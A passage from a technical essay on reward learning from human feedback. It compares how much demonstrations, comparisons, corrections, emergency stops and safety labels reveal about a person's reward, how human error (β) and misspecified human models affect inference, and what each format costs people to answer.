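Suppose a room has three paths to the far side. The shortest takes 6 moves and breaks a vase, while two detours around it take 8 and 12 moves. The person's reward deducts p points per move and q points for breaking the vase, but the learner knows neither number. Each possible pair (p, q) can be plotted on a plane.

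If the person prefers the 8-move detour to the short path, then 8p ≤ 6p + q, so q ≥ 2p. That answer rules out all values of p and q on one side of the line q = 2p and leaves a half-plane, or a *half-space* when there are more than two features. A demonstration of the 8-move detour gives the same constraint, and it also shows that 8p ≤ 12p, so p ≥ 0, because the person passed over the 12-move detour too.

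The table shows what share of a circle around zero the feasible reward region covers after each kind of feedback. The true values are p = 1 and q = 4, so the three paths carry penalties of 10, 8 and 12 points.

| Feedback | What the learner can conclude | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% |
| One comparison (8-move detour over short path) | q ≥ 2p | 50% |
| One demonstration (8-move detour) | q ≥ 2p and p ≥ 0 | 7.4% |
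| All three possible comparisons | 2p ≤ q ≤ 6p | 4.8% |

The upper limit in the last row comes from comparing the two worse paths. The person prefers the short path to the 12-move detour, so 6p + q ≤ 12p. No demonstration in this room can show that preference, because the person prefers the 8-move detour to both paths. A learner with only demonstrations could not rule out that the vase is worth 100 moves.

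How much a demonstration reveals also depends on where it starts. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gives the example of a six-cell grid with the goal in one corner and a grey cell beside it. From the corner on the other side of the grey cell, the best route is the longer one that avoids it. A demonstration of that route shows that the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, which is all that the person's policy can reveal about the trade-off. The other demonstration in the example shows only that grey is no better than white.

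### Why the ranking reverses

Larian and colleagues compared four formats in a small grid with two features. With five randomly chosen pieces of feedback in each format, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible rewards the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

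A demonstration puts many constraints on the reward at once, but once the learner knows the best path from every starting square, further demonstrations add no new ones. A comparison adds only one constraint, but the person can compare any two paths, so comparisons can provide far more constraints in total.

Comparisons do best only when feedback is unlimited. When the researchers varied the budget from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces. The result therefore supports starting with demonstrations when the budget is small.

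According to three propositions, unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region of possible rewards than each of the other formats. The first step in each proof is to treat every answer in the other format as a special kind of comparison, so the full set of comparisons includes all of that format's cuts. The second step is to find a comparison that the other format can't make.

| Format | The comparison it makes | A comparison it can't make |
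|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The best path over another from the same start | Between two paths that both fall short of the best |
| Correction | A better path over a worse one from the same start | Between paths with different starts |
| Emergency stop | A path cut short over the same path continued | With a path whose features the first path lacks |

The second step assumes that, for each format, some comparison would rule out a sizeable set of reward functions that the format leaves possible. This assumption is close to the conclusion, and it isn't always true. In the three-path room, all the paths start from the same square, so unlimited corrections would reveal exactly as much as unlimited comparisons.

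The propositions also don't rank the other three formats. Corrections should reveal at least as much as demonstrations, because a person could correct every path to the best one. But the claim that demonstrations reveal more than stops rests on the picture from one small grid. The analysis also understates what stops can reveal, because it ignores what the learner could infer when the person lets the robot carry on.

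A more serious problem arises when moves can fail. Suppose hurrying past the vase takes 6 moves and breaks it 30% of the time, while the detour always takes 8 moves. With p = 1 and q = 4, hurrying loses 7.2 points on average and the detour loses 8, so the person demonstrates hurrying. From this the system can infer that 0.3q ≤ 2p, or q ≤ 6.7p. It can't infer this limit from comparisons between finished paths, because the person would rank the lucky short path first, the detour second and the unlucky short path last for any q above 2p.

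Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach the same conclusion in general. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the paths, and when outcomes are uncertain, the order isn't always enough to find the best policy. One remedy is to have the person compare two policies by their average results. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add this as a separate kind of feedback.

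### Where a yes/no label cuts

Larian's study left out binary safety labels, but the same geometry applies to them. An error-free evaluator with a fixed threshold gives the same answer about breaking the same vase every time, so repeated labels rule out no more possible rewards than the first one did, and they never show how bad breaking the vase is.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes "bound queries", which ask whether the reward for an action is at least some number b. If the learner can choose b, each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers can narrow it about a thousandfold.

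Few people could say whether a vase is worth more than 4.5 points, but a learner can ask much the same question by having them choose whether the robot should break the vase or take 5 extra moves to avoid it. Changing the length of the detour changes the threshold that the vase's value is compared against.

### When a smaller region helps

Like information gain, the size of the region is only a rough guide to how well the robot will behave. Suppose the learner is given the penalty for each move, which is 1 point. In the three-path room, the demonstration shows only that q is above 2, while the three comparisons narrow it to between 2 and 6. The narrower range doesn't change what the robot should do there, because the 8-move detour is best in either case.

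In a second room, the only way round the vase takes 5 extra moves. The demonstration alone leaves open the possibility that breaking the vase is arbitrarily bad, so a cautious robot takes the detour, which wastes at most 3 points. After the comparisons, breaking the vase loses at most 1 point compared with the detour, so the cautious robot breaks it, which is the right choice because q is really 4.

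Lazzati and Metelli turn this reasoning into a measure of how uninformative a set of feedback is for a given purpose:

I = min over x of max over r in R of L(r, x)

R is the feasible reward region, x is something the robot might do, and L(r, x) is the loss from doing x if r is the true reward. In the second room, the measure I is 3 after the demonstration and 1 after the comparisons. Unlike the size of the region, this measure can depend on the job the robot has to do.

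In one example, after six pieces of feedback, the strength of a person's preference between two policies could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback, as most methods do, could double that maximum error.

The region's size can also be misleading when two actions are equally good. If a person demonstrates both, the two cuts keep opposite sides of the same line, so only the line remains. It has no area, even though it still contains many reward functions. Brown and Niekum tested an earlier method that chose demonstrations by shrinking the region's volume. In 20 grids with eight features, it stopped after an average of 5 to 8 demonstrated actions, depending on its settings, and the robot then chose wrongly in 19% to 31% of states. Their own method picks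 demonstrations until they supply every cut that matters. It used 17 actions, and the robot chose wrongly in 0.7% of states.

### What one environment can't reveal

Some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the person gives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If every path on offer reaches the far side, the learner can't find out how much the person values getting there. This matters only when the robot has to decide whether to cross at all.

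Demonstrations have a different limitation, which is that they can't distinguish reward functions that give each action the same average reward. Suppose a robot that squeezes past a vase slips into it 20% of the time. One reward function subtracts 10 points for each slip, and another subtracts 2 points for each attempt. Both subtract 2 points per attempt on average, so they lead to identical demonstrations. On a wet floor where the robot slips half the time, the first subtracts 5 points on average and the second still subtracts 2. If both subtract 3 extra points for going round the vase, the first now favours going round and the second favours squeezing past. A comparison between a path with a slip and one without would have distinguished the two functions.

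Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations from one environment may not constrain the value of moves in another. Suppose some moves have different chances of success in the two environments. For any average values we choose for those moves in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits all the demonstrations from the old one. The result applies to rewards that can depend on where a move lands.

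They also show that combining two formats with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone. But they suggest collecting feedback in several environments, because most formats seem to have similar blind spots within a single one.

Larian and colleagues prove that one environment may not be enough to identify the reward, even when the learner has every format and unlimited feedback. Suppose the first room has no sofa. Changing a 3-point penalty for bumping a sofa to a 3-point bonus doesn't affect the reward of any path in that room, so no feedback there can rule out the bonus. In a second room with a sofa, the same change reverses some of the person's preferences. The theorem covers any combination of features that never varies in the first environment but does vary in the second.

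The reward can remain ambiguous even when every feature varies. The three-path room involves a trade-off between moves and a vase, but even after unlimited comparisons there, q could be anywhere from 2p to 6p. Larian's team drew 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid and found that the region consistent with all the optimal demonstrations ranged from a thin wedge to a large part of the map.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that an expert's demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments typically determine the reward up to an added constant, if the expert acts partly at random in a known way. The frequency of each action then shows how strongly the expert favours it, whereas an error-free choice shows only which option is better. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis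 to any number of experts.

### Choosing environments as well as questions

Larian's method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses both where to give feedback and what feedback to give. It first lists every cut that feedback could make in any of the training environments. It then adds environments one at a time, each time picking the one that offers the most new cuts, until it has covered the list. Finally, it chooses pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

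The researchers tested HSCOT in a 6 × 6 grid and in a lava world, comparing it with picking the same amount of feedback at random. For each of the two, they generated 50 environments with the same true reward but different layouts, and held out 10 for testing. They repeated this with 10 random seeds.

With HSCOT, regret was zero for every format in the held-out grids and close to zero in the held-out lava worlds. Random feedback left more regret in every case. HSCOT also covered every possible cut, because it doesn't stop until it has. The number of environments it needed better shows how the formats differ.

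| Format | Environments used, grid | Environments used, lava world |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Comparison | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Correction | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Emergency stop | 5.8 | 12.0 |

The lava world is the closest of these tests to teaching a robot to avoid harm. Its true reward subtracts 8 points for standing on lava, 2 for standing next to it and 0.05 for each step, and it also penalises distance from the goal. With randomly chosen feedback, emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons. People stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava, so the stops give direct information about the largest penalty. Two random paths rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so many random comparisons are useless. A format that ranks last in general can therefore do better than one that ranks first if its feedback is about the dangerous states.

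Stops were still poor at teaching the rest of the task. In maps of 50 lava layouts taught with HSCOT, average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with each of the other formats. Baur and colleagues found the same weakness in a grid world.

These results show how well a perfect teacher could do. HSCOT needs the true reward, because the correct answers determine which cuts are on its list, so a learner couldn't use it to choose its own questions. Random feedback is a weak baseline, and a learner that chose questions by information gain might have come much closer to HSCOT. A demonstration of a whole path counts as one piece of feedback, the same as a single comparison, although it usually takes more effort. The results also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the teacher and the learner share.

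This also assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes, though a learner can loosen the cuts to allow for some. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward by no more than a stated amount. Under that assumption, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the region of possible rewards. It always shrinks the region if the new demonstrator spends enough time on actions that nobody has shown before, relative to the stated limit on their shortfall.

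A learner that doesn't know the reward can still choose which environments to ask for demonstrations in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learner ask in each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it asks wherever it expects to learn the most. They prove that the loss in the available environments then shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. Any other environment may have a further loss that no number of demonstrations can remove, because it comes from features of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

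In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version with the proof caught up with the faster learner after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. With no goal to reach, the expert wandered evenly, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. The learner can draw this conclusion only because it knows how randomly the expert acts. If its model of the expert is wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

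## How human error changes which format is best

When the person makes no mistakes, a demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than a single comparison. But people do make mistakes, and they may make far more when steering a robot than when choosing between two videos. Ghosal and colleagues studied learners that account for this difference by giving each format its own β.

For comparisons, they use the choice model in its usual form. For demonstrations and emergency stops, their versions are:

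P(demonstration) = product over its steps of exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

P(stop at step t) = exp(β·r(path up to t)) / Σ_k exp(β·r(path up to k))

Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the reward the person can expect afterwards if they keep acting just as noisily.

To measure β, the researchers give a person a reward function, such as points for stepping on each colour of tile, and ask for feedback that fits it. The learner is given the same reward function, so β is the only unknown. The learner then estimates β as the value that makes the person's answers most likely. For example, if one path is worth 2 points more than another and the person picks it 73% of the time, β is ½·ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.5.

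In simulations on 10 × 10 grids, the learner fitted β from 20 pieces of feedback and then inferred an unknown reward function from five more. Its estimates of β were off by about 0.05 on average. When the simulated people were very unreliable, it did significantly better than a learner with β fixed at 1, and about as well as one given the true value.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

When people were *more* reliable than the learner assumed, regret hardly changed. Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions:

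1. If the person picks the best option, the true reward function fits that answer at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the learner becomes, from ignoring the answer at β = 0 to treating it as a hard constraint when β is very large.
3. If the person picks an option worth g points less than the best, the probability of that answer under the true reward function is at most e^(−βg), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

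Someone with the careful reward function who picks the short path by mistake gives up 2 points. A learner that initially gave "careful" a 50% probability then lowers it to 27% if it assumes β = 0.5, 12% if it assumes β = 1, and 0.005% if it assumes β = 5.

The first proposition isn't quite right, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the choice model. Suppose the vase penalty is 4 points and the learner's other candidate value is 10. With β = 1, the probability that the person correctly picks the detour is 88% if the penalty is 4 and 99.97% if it is 10, so a correct answer shifts the learner's estimate towards the wrong value. A weaker claim does hold. A correct answer can never come close to ruling out the true reward function the way a mistake can, because its probability under that function is always at least one divided by the number of options.

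Underestimating β still made the inferred reward values less accurate in the simulations, even though the robot behaved about as well. Those values matter when a robot weighs a learned penalty against a task reward it already knows. Suppose each move loses the robot 1 point and, over many comparisons, the person picks the 8-move detour over the short path 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a 2-point preference and a vase penalty of 4. One that assumes 0.5 infers a penalty of 6, and one that assumes 2 infers a penalty of 3. If the person usually protects the vase, underestimating β is therefore the more cautious error, because it makes the robot take detours that aren't worth the extra moves, while overestimating β makes it break vases it should have spared.

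### When comparisons overtake demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues expected demonstrations to be the most informative format whenever the person was equally reliable in all formats. They found that this was true only at high β, and that comparisons were more informative at low β.

For example, suppose a robot has to put a vase in one of 64 places. The person's favourite is one of four candidates, all equally likely. The favourite is worth 1 point and every other place is worth 0.

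Start with β = 1 and a comparison between two of the candidates. If one of them is the favourite, the person picks it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty about their answer. If neither is, they pick at random, which leaves 1 bit. Before hearing the answer, the learner considers both choices equally likely, so its own uncertainty is 1 bit:

gain = 1 − (0.84 + 0.84 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.08 bits

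In a demonstration, the person can choose any of the 64 places. They choose the favourite with probability e/(e + 63), or 4.14%, and each other place with probability 1.52%. Averaged over the four possible favourites, each candidate has a probability of (4.14 + 3 × 1.52)/4 = 2.18%. The remaining 60 places are equally likely whichever candidate is the favourite, so choosing one of them tells the learner nothing:

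gain = 0.0414·log₂(0.0414/0.0218) + 3 × 0.0152·log₂(0.0152/0.0218) ≈ 0.015 bits

At β = 6, the person almost always picks the favourite when a comparison includes it, leaving only 0.02 bits of uncertainty. The comparison gains 1 − (0.02 + 0.02 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.49 bits. In a demonstration, the person now chooses the favourite 86.5% of the time and each other place 0.21% of the time, and the average for a candidate is 21.8%:

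gain = 0.865·log₂(0.865/0.218) + 3 × 0.0021·log₂(0.0021/0.218) ≈ 1.68 bits

The table adds a yes/no label on one candidate, assuming that the person says "yes" when the value they perceive is above 0.5.

| Format | Gain at β = 1 | Gain at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.015 bits | 1.68 bits |
| Comparison | 0.08 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Yes/no label | 0.03 bits | 0.57 bits |

At β = 1, 91% of demonstrations end at one of the 60 useless places, which a comparison excludes from the options. At β = 6, demonstrations rarely end there, and a single demonstration can distinguish all four candidates at once. Demonstrations overtake comparisons when β is just above 3.

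Comparisons beat the other formats at low β only because the learner can limit them to candidate places. If it compared two of the 64 places at random, both would be candidates 0.3% of the time.

Ghosal and colleagues built a more elaborate example in which the ranking of demonstrations and comparisons switches near β = 1. The person may care about any of several things, each with two extreme options and a number of mild ones. Adding mild options favours comparisons, because an unreliable demonstrator is likely to choose one of them and reveal little. Adding more things the person might care about favours demonstrations, because a comparison is then more likely to involve something the person doesn't care about.

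### Choosing a format with the right β

The gap can be much wider if reliability differs between formats. Suppose the person placing the vase is clumsy with the robot's controls (β = 1) but good at pointing to one of two pictures (β = 6). A comparison then provides about 33 times as much information as a demonstration. A learner that assumes β = 6 for both will still choose the demonstration, because it calculates that the demonstration will provide 1.68 bits.

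Ghosal and colleagues simulated a similar mismatch, with a true β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The learner could use either these values or a default of 1, both when choosing what to ask and when interpreting the answer. The right values mattered most for choosing what to ask. Once the learner was asking for comparisons, the default only underestimated their reliability, which did little harm.

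The result changed when the true β values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and the learner assumed 10 for every format. Demonstrations were the most reliable format, and the learner mostly requested them even with the wrong β. But it greatly overestimated their reliability, so having the right β values mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing a format. The advice to guess low is therefore safer for interpretation than for choosing a format, since a low guess for the most reliable format can stop the learner from using it.

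Then, in a user study, seven people aged 21 to 58 gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's marker keep sliding in its last direction unless the player pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. The learner fitted β on four of the reward functions and then inferred the fifth.

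| What the learner used | Benefit of fitting β over assuming 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Significant (p = 0.02) |
| Comparisons only | Not significant (p = 0.34) |
| Its own choice between the two | Significant (p = 0.0001) |

The study shows that a learner can adapt when one format is hard to use, but it isn't evidence that demonstrations are harder in general. Every participant gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons, so practice may have widened the gap between the two formats. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, who followed a reward function shown on the screen instead of their own preferences.

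Baur and colleagues tested formats with noisy simulated people, as did *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). In two of Baur's grids, a learner that used only demonstrations did better than one that used only comparisons when the assumed β was right, but its score fell more when it underestimated the noise. On a scale where 100 is near-optimal, scores with demonstrations fell from 80 to 15 in one grid and from 95 to 10 in the other. Scores with comparisons fell from 59 to 47 and from 80 to 20.

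### Errors that follow a pattern

β describes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases in demonstrations:

- Short-sighted people give too little weight to later rewards.
- People with an extremal bias judge a path by its most intense moments.
- Optimists overestimate the chance of a good outcome, and pessimists underestimate it.

Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases, even though no value of β describes any of these people exactly. For people who were both short-sighted and extremal, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted one and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases, on a scale where 1 is as bad as moving at random. A low β makes the learner give less weight to biased answers, without correcting them.

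Fitting β didn't help with optimism or pessimism, because the best β varied so much between reward functions that a value measured on a known one didn't carry over to an unknown one. Fitting also fell short when a bias was so strong that every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally well. This happened even with extreme short-sightedness, where the fitted model predicted the person's behaviour closely. A good fit to behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the right reward function.

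The same bias can distort one format and not another. Someone who thinks the robot never slips may steer it close to a vase in a demonstration, but that belief won't affect their judgement of two finished paths. Short-sightedness can distort comparisons too. Fitting β helped substantially with comparisons from short-sighted people but made little difference with their stops.

A learner can do much better if it correctly models the person's bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a biased person as randomly noisy did more harm than the bias itself. In one example, a short-sighted person goes for a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see a better one at the top. A learner that treats this person as randomly noisy assumes they saw both rewards, and infers that the bottom one is nearly as good.

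### How accurate the model of the person has to be

Nobody has a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a disastrous one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can lead to a disastrous one. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward function is far from the one the learner infers. This person's behaviour departs from the learner's model only at the exact actions that appear in the data.

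Hong and colleagues reply that real people are unlikely to behave so perversely. They assume that the model and the person are both *strongly log-concave*, which roughly means that if raising some reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, where c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

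To check this on human data, the researchers had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them. As the learner's model of the player was gradually changed from a near-perfect pilot to that program, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the learner only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad, which is much easier than learning how a person weighs a vase against a sofa.

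Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a 0.01-point penalty for breaking a vase is numerically close to a 0.01-point bonus, but the two can lead to opposite behaviour. They also object that the proof assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They instead measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

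*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learner that assumes error-free demonstrations can't tolerate any misspecification, while one that assumes noisy choices can tolerate many kinds. Neither can tolerate a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future or how actions affect the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the failure over how actions work to reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under one set of probabilities but not another. For example, two reward functions might lead to the same behaviour when a robot slips 20% of the time but to different behaviour when it slips half the time.

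In this theory, a wrong β is harmless because the learner observes the person's whole policy exactly. Doubling the assumed β halves every inferred reward, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. β matters in Ghosal's experiments because the learner gets only a few answers, and β determines how much each one counts. It also matters when the learner combines formats, because an error in one format's β gives that format too much or too little weight.

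A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered, as with the shopper and the peanuts. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a larger set of options. Average regret was 2.06 in the worst of their cases, but 0.23 when the robot's set also included everything the person had considered. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because both options are shown, an advantage that β doesn't capture.

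### Estimating reliability without a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt a reward function just to calibrate a robot. Estimating β from ordinary feedback is still uncommon. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations need the designer to set β, and leaves estimating β in its own method to future work. Baur's system has separate noise settings for each format and can in principle infer them along with the reward.

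The main obstacle is that β can't be interpreted until the reward's scale is fixed. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that a very rational agent playing for low stakes looks the same as a very irrational one playing for high stakes.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, get round this by fixing the scale of the rewards. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating a β for each worker who answers comparisons, without knowing the correct answers. On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a model that treated all workers as equally reliable. The gain was small, perhaps because the people who collected the data had already removed poor workers. When the researchers added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the workers, methods that ignored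 reliability got much worse, while this one held up well.

The same approach could estimate a β for each format instead of each worker. Doubling the rewards halves every β but doesn't change the ratios between them, so a learner could find that comparisons are ten times as reliable as demonstrations. These ratios are enough to choose a format, because expected information gain depends only on β multiplied by differences in reward.

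A robot that already knows its task reward can also measure β without asking anyone to pretend. If each move loses 1 point, the robot can ask the person to choose between a 6-move and an 8-move path that both avoid the vase, and see how often they pick the longer one. This works as long as the person cares about extra moves as much as the robot assumes and is equally careful when a vase is involved.

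Some methods let β be negative so that they can learn from people who consistently give the wrong answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that reversing the reward function and the sign of every β doesn't change the probability of any answer, so its method relies on most of the experts being reliable. If most people misunderstood a safety question in the same way, such a method could classify the few who got it right as unreliable.

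One β per format may also be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β across comparisons according to the expected reliability of each answer. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β because people may neglect some features while demonstrating. Their robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations, so it doesn't need the person's reward function.

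But if the distance from a laptop varies across demonstrations, the person may have forgotten about the laptop or may not care about it, and the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well. The robot therefore names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. It then gives the old and new demonstrations different βs for that feature. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward function significantly better than random ones.

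## What answering costs people, and whether they answer

An informative, accurate format can still be a poor choice if answering tires people or if they ignore the requests. AFS accounts for both through the query cost C(f) and the response probability ψ(f). These terms help only if formats differ in how much effort they take and how willing people are to answer, and if a robot can learn how large these differences are.

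### How much effort each format takes

Anand and colleagues measured effort in a study of 30 people who taught a robot arm to deliver objects without hitting obstacles. For a binary safety label, people watched a simulated move on a screen and clicked "yes" or "no". For a demonstration, they guided the arm by hand to a safe position. After practising each format, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire about six aspects of workload, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Ratings ran from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

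Labels had an average rating of 2.11 and demonstrations 2.62 (p = 0.026). No other pair of formats differed significantly, including labels and corrections, even though corrections also required moving the arm by hand. The gap of 0.51 is less than a tenth of the scale's range, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. Format explained only about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

*Asking Smarter Questions* compared two groups of 12 people on a scale from 0 to 100. One group had answered comparisons on a screen, and the other had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study by Merker and colleagues.

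| | Comparisons | Demonstrations by hand | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Physical demand accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in overall workload between demonstrating a motion and choosing between two. The rest of the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the study gives no evidence that choosing is mentally easier.

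The two studies' results are more similar than their p-values suggest. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the AFS ratings are 18.5 for labels and 27 for demonstrations. The gap is 8.5 points, compared with 6.8 in the other study. The AFS study was more likely to detect such a gap because it had more participants and each rated every format.

However, one group rated its workload after 20 comparisons, and the other after six demonstrations plus three practice ones. The table therefore probably overstates how much work a single comparison takes relative to a single demonstration.

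Workload ratings are also hard to convert into costs. AFS divides by C(f), so it needs the ratio of one format's cost to another's. Rescaling the same answers from 1–7 to 0–100 changes the cost of a demonstration from 1.24 to 1.46 times that of a label. Seconds don't have this problem, because zero seconds means no time, but they leave out physical strain. In Merker's earlier study, a demonstration took 15 to 17 seconds on average, while Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' participants labelled a word in 4.4 seconds.

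Both ratios are far below the 4 to 1 that Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed for INQUIRE. A ratio of about 1.5 matters when two formats are almost equally informative. In the room with three paths, a demonstration provided 0.47 bits and a yes/no label 0.45, so the label would be the better choice because it is less demanding. The ratio wouldn't matter for the person who was clumsy with the robot's controls but good at pointing to pictures, because a comparison gave the learner 33 times as much information as a demonstration.

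### One format, several costs

How much effort a format takes also depends on how the robot asks. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, people answered some comparisons without explanation and others after a message naming the feature the robot was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. Workload was about 25 without the message and about 17 with it, a significant difference. The two-sentence message saved about as much effort as replacing demonstrations with comparisons. Comparisons without the message scored about the same as demonstrations, although the paper didn't test that difference.

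Naming the feature lowered workload much less for people giving demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, their average workload was 28.1 without an explanation and 25.6 with one, and the difference was not significant. Merker and colleagues point out that people had to guide the same arm through the same motion in both cases.

The explanations made comparisons less work, but people didn't significantly prefer comparisons that included them. One participant liked being told what to look at, while another preferred to weigh all the features themselves.

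The demonstration study found a similar split. Its 12 participants gave demonstrations after three kinds of request, in which the robot gave no context, showed its own best attempt, or named the feature it was unsure about. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred the robot's attempt and two preferred no context. The researchers concluded that "no single feedback modality works for all users". All three requests asked for a demonstration, so the result does not show whether people prefer demonstrations to labels or comparisons. It does support using each person's own costs and response probabilities, as AFS does, instead of averages.

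### Asking people whether they would answer

Before the main part of the AFS study, each participant answered four practice requests in each format: binary safety labels, corrections, comparisons and demonstrations. After practicing a format, they rated how likely they would be to respond to such a request, which gave the robot ψ, and how much effort it took, which gave it C.

This is quick, and it produces a separate model for each person. But four requests are too few to make anyone tired of a format. The participants had also come to a laboratory for an hour to teach a robot in exchange for a $15 gift card, whereas someone cooking dinner at home has better reasons to ignore a robot's requests. Anand and colleagues don't report in the main text how often people left requests unanswered, so the study doesn't show whether the stated probabilities were right. Participants rated how well AFS's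 choice of formats matched their preferences at 3.79 out of 7, just below the midpoint.

Overstating every ψ by the same factor would do little harm, because the formats would keep their order on answers per unit of effort. It would do more harm if people overestimated their patience most for the formats that take the most work. Suppose a robot ranks formats by value × ψ / C, where C is the effort an answer takes, and a correction is five times as valuable as a label but takes three times the effort.

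| | ψ, stated | Score | ψ, actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary safety label | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correction | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The robot would ask for corrections when it should ask for labels.

A robot could correct this by treating the stated figure as a first guess. For example, it could count a stated 60% as 10 imaginary requests with 6 answers. If the person then answers 2 of 10 real requests, the estimate falls to 8/20, or 40%. If they have answered 8 after a total of 40 real requests, it is 14/50, or 28%. AFS instead keeps ψ fixed once the questions begin.

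### Proactive learning

Researchers modelled unhelpful labellers long before AFS. In *active learning*, a program chooses which items a person should label. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) objected in *Proactive learning* that such programs assumed a single labeller who was never wrong, always answered and never charged more for a harder item. They dropped all these assumptions and had the program choose the labeller and the item together, within a budget.

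Donmez and Carbonell dealt with reluctance, mistakes and varying prices in separate algorithms, each built around the value of a label divided by its cost. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, combined them into one score for asking labeller o about item x:

U(x, o) = P_r(x, o) · P_c(x, o) · V(x, o) / C(x, o)

P_r is the chance that the labeller responds, P_c is the chance that the response is correct, V is the value of the information and C is the cost. The program uses these scores to rank the items. A planner then decides whom to ask about each item, looking several requests ahead.

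The same rule can choose between formats if each format counts as a separate labeller. AFS has counterparts to P_r and C but none to P_c, because it assumes that every answer is accurate. The made-up numbers below show how this assumption can affect the choice.

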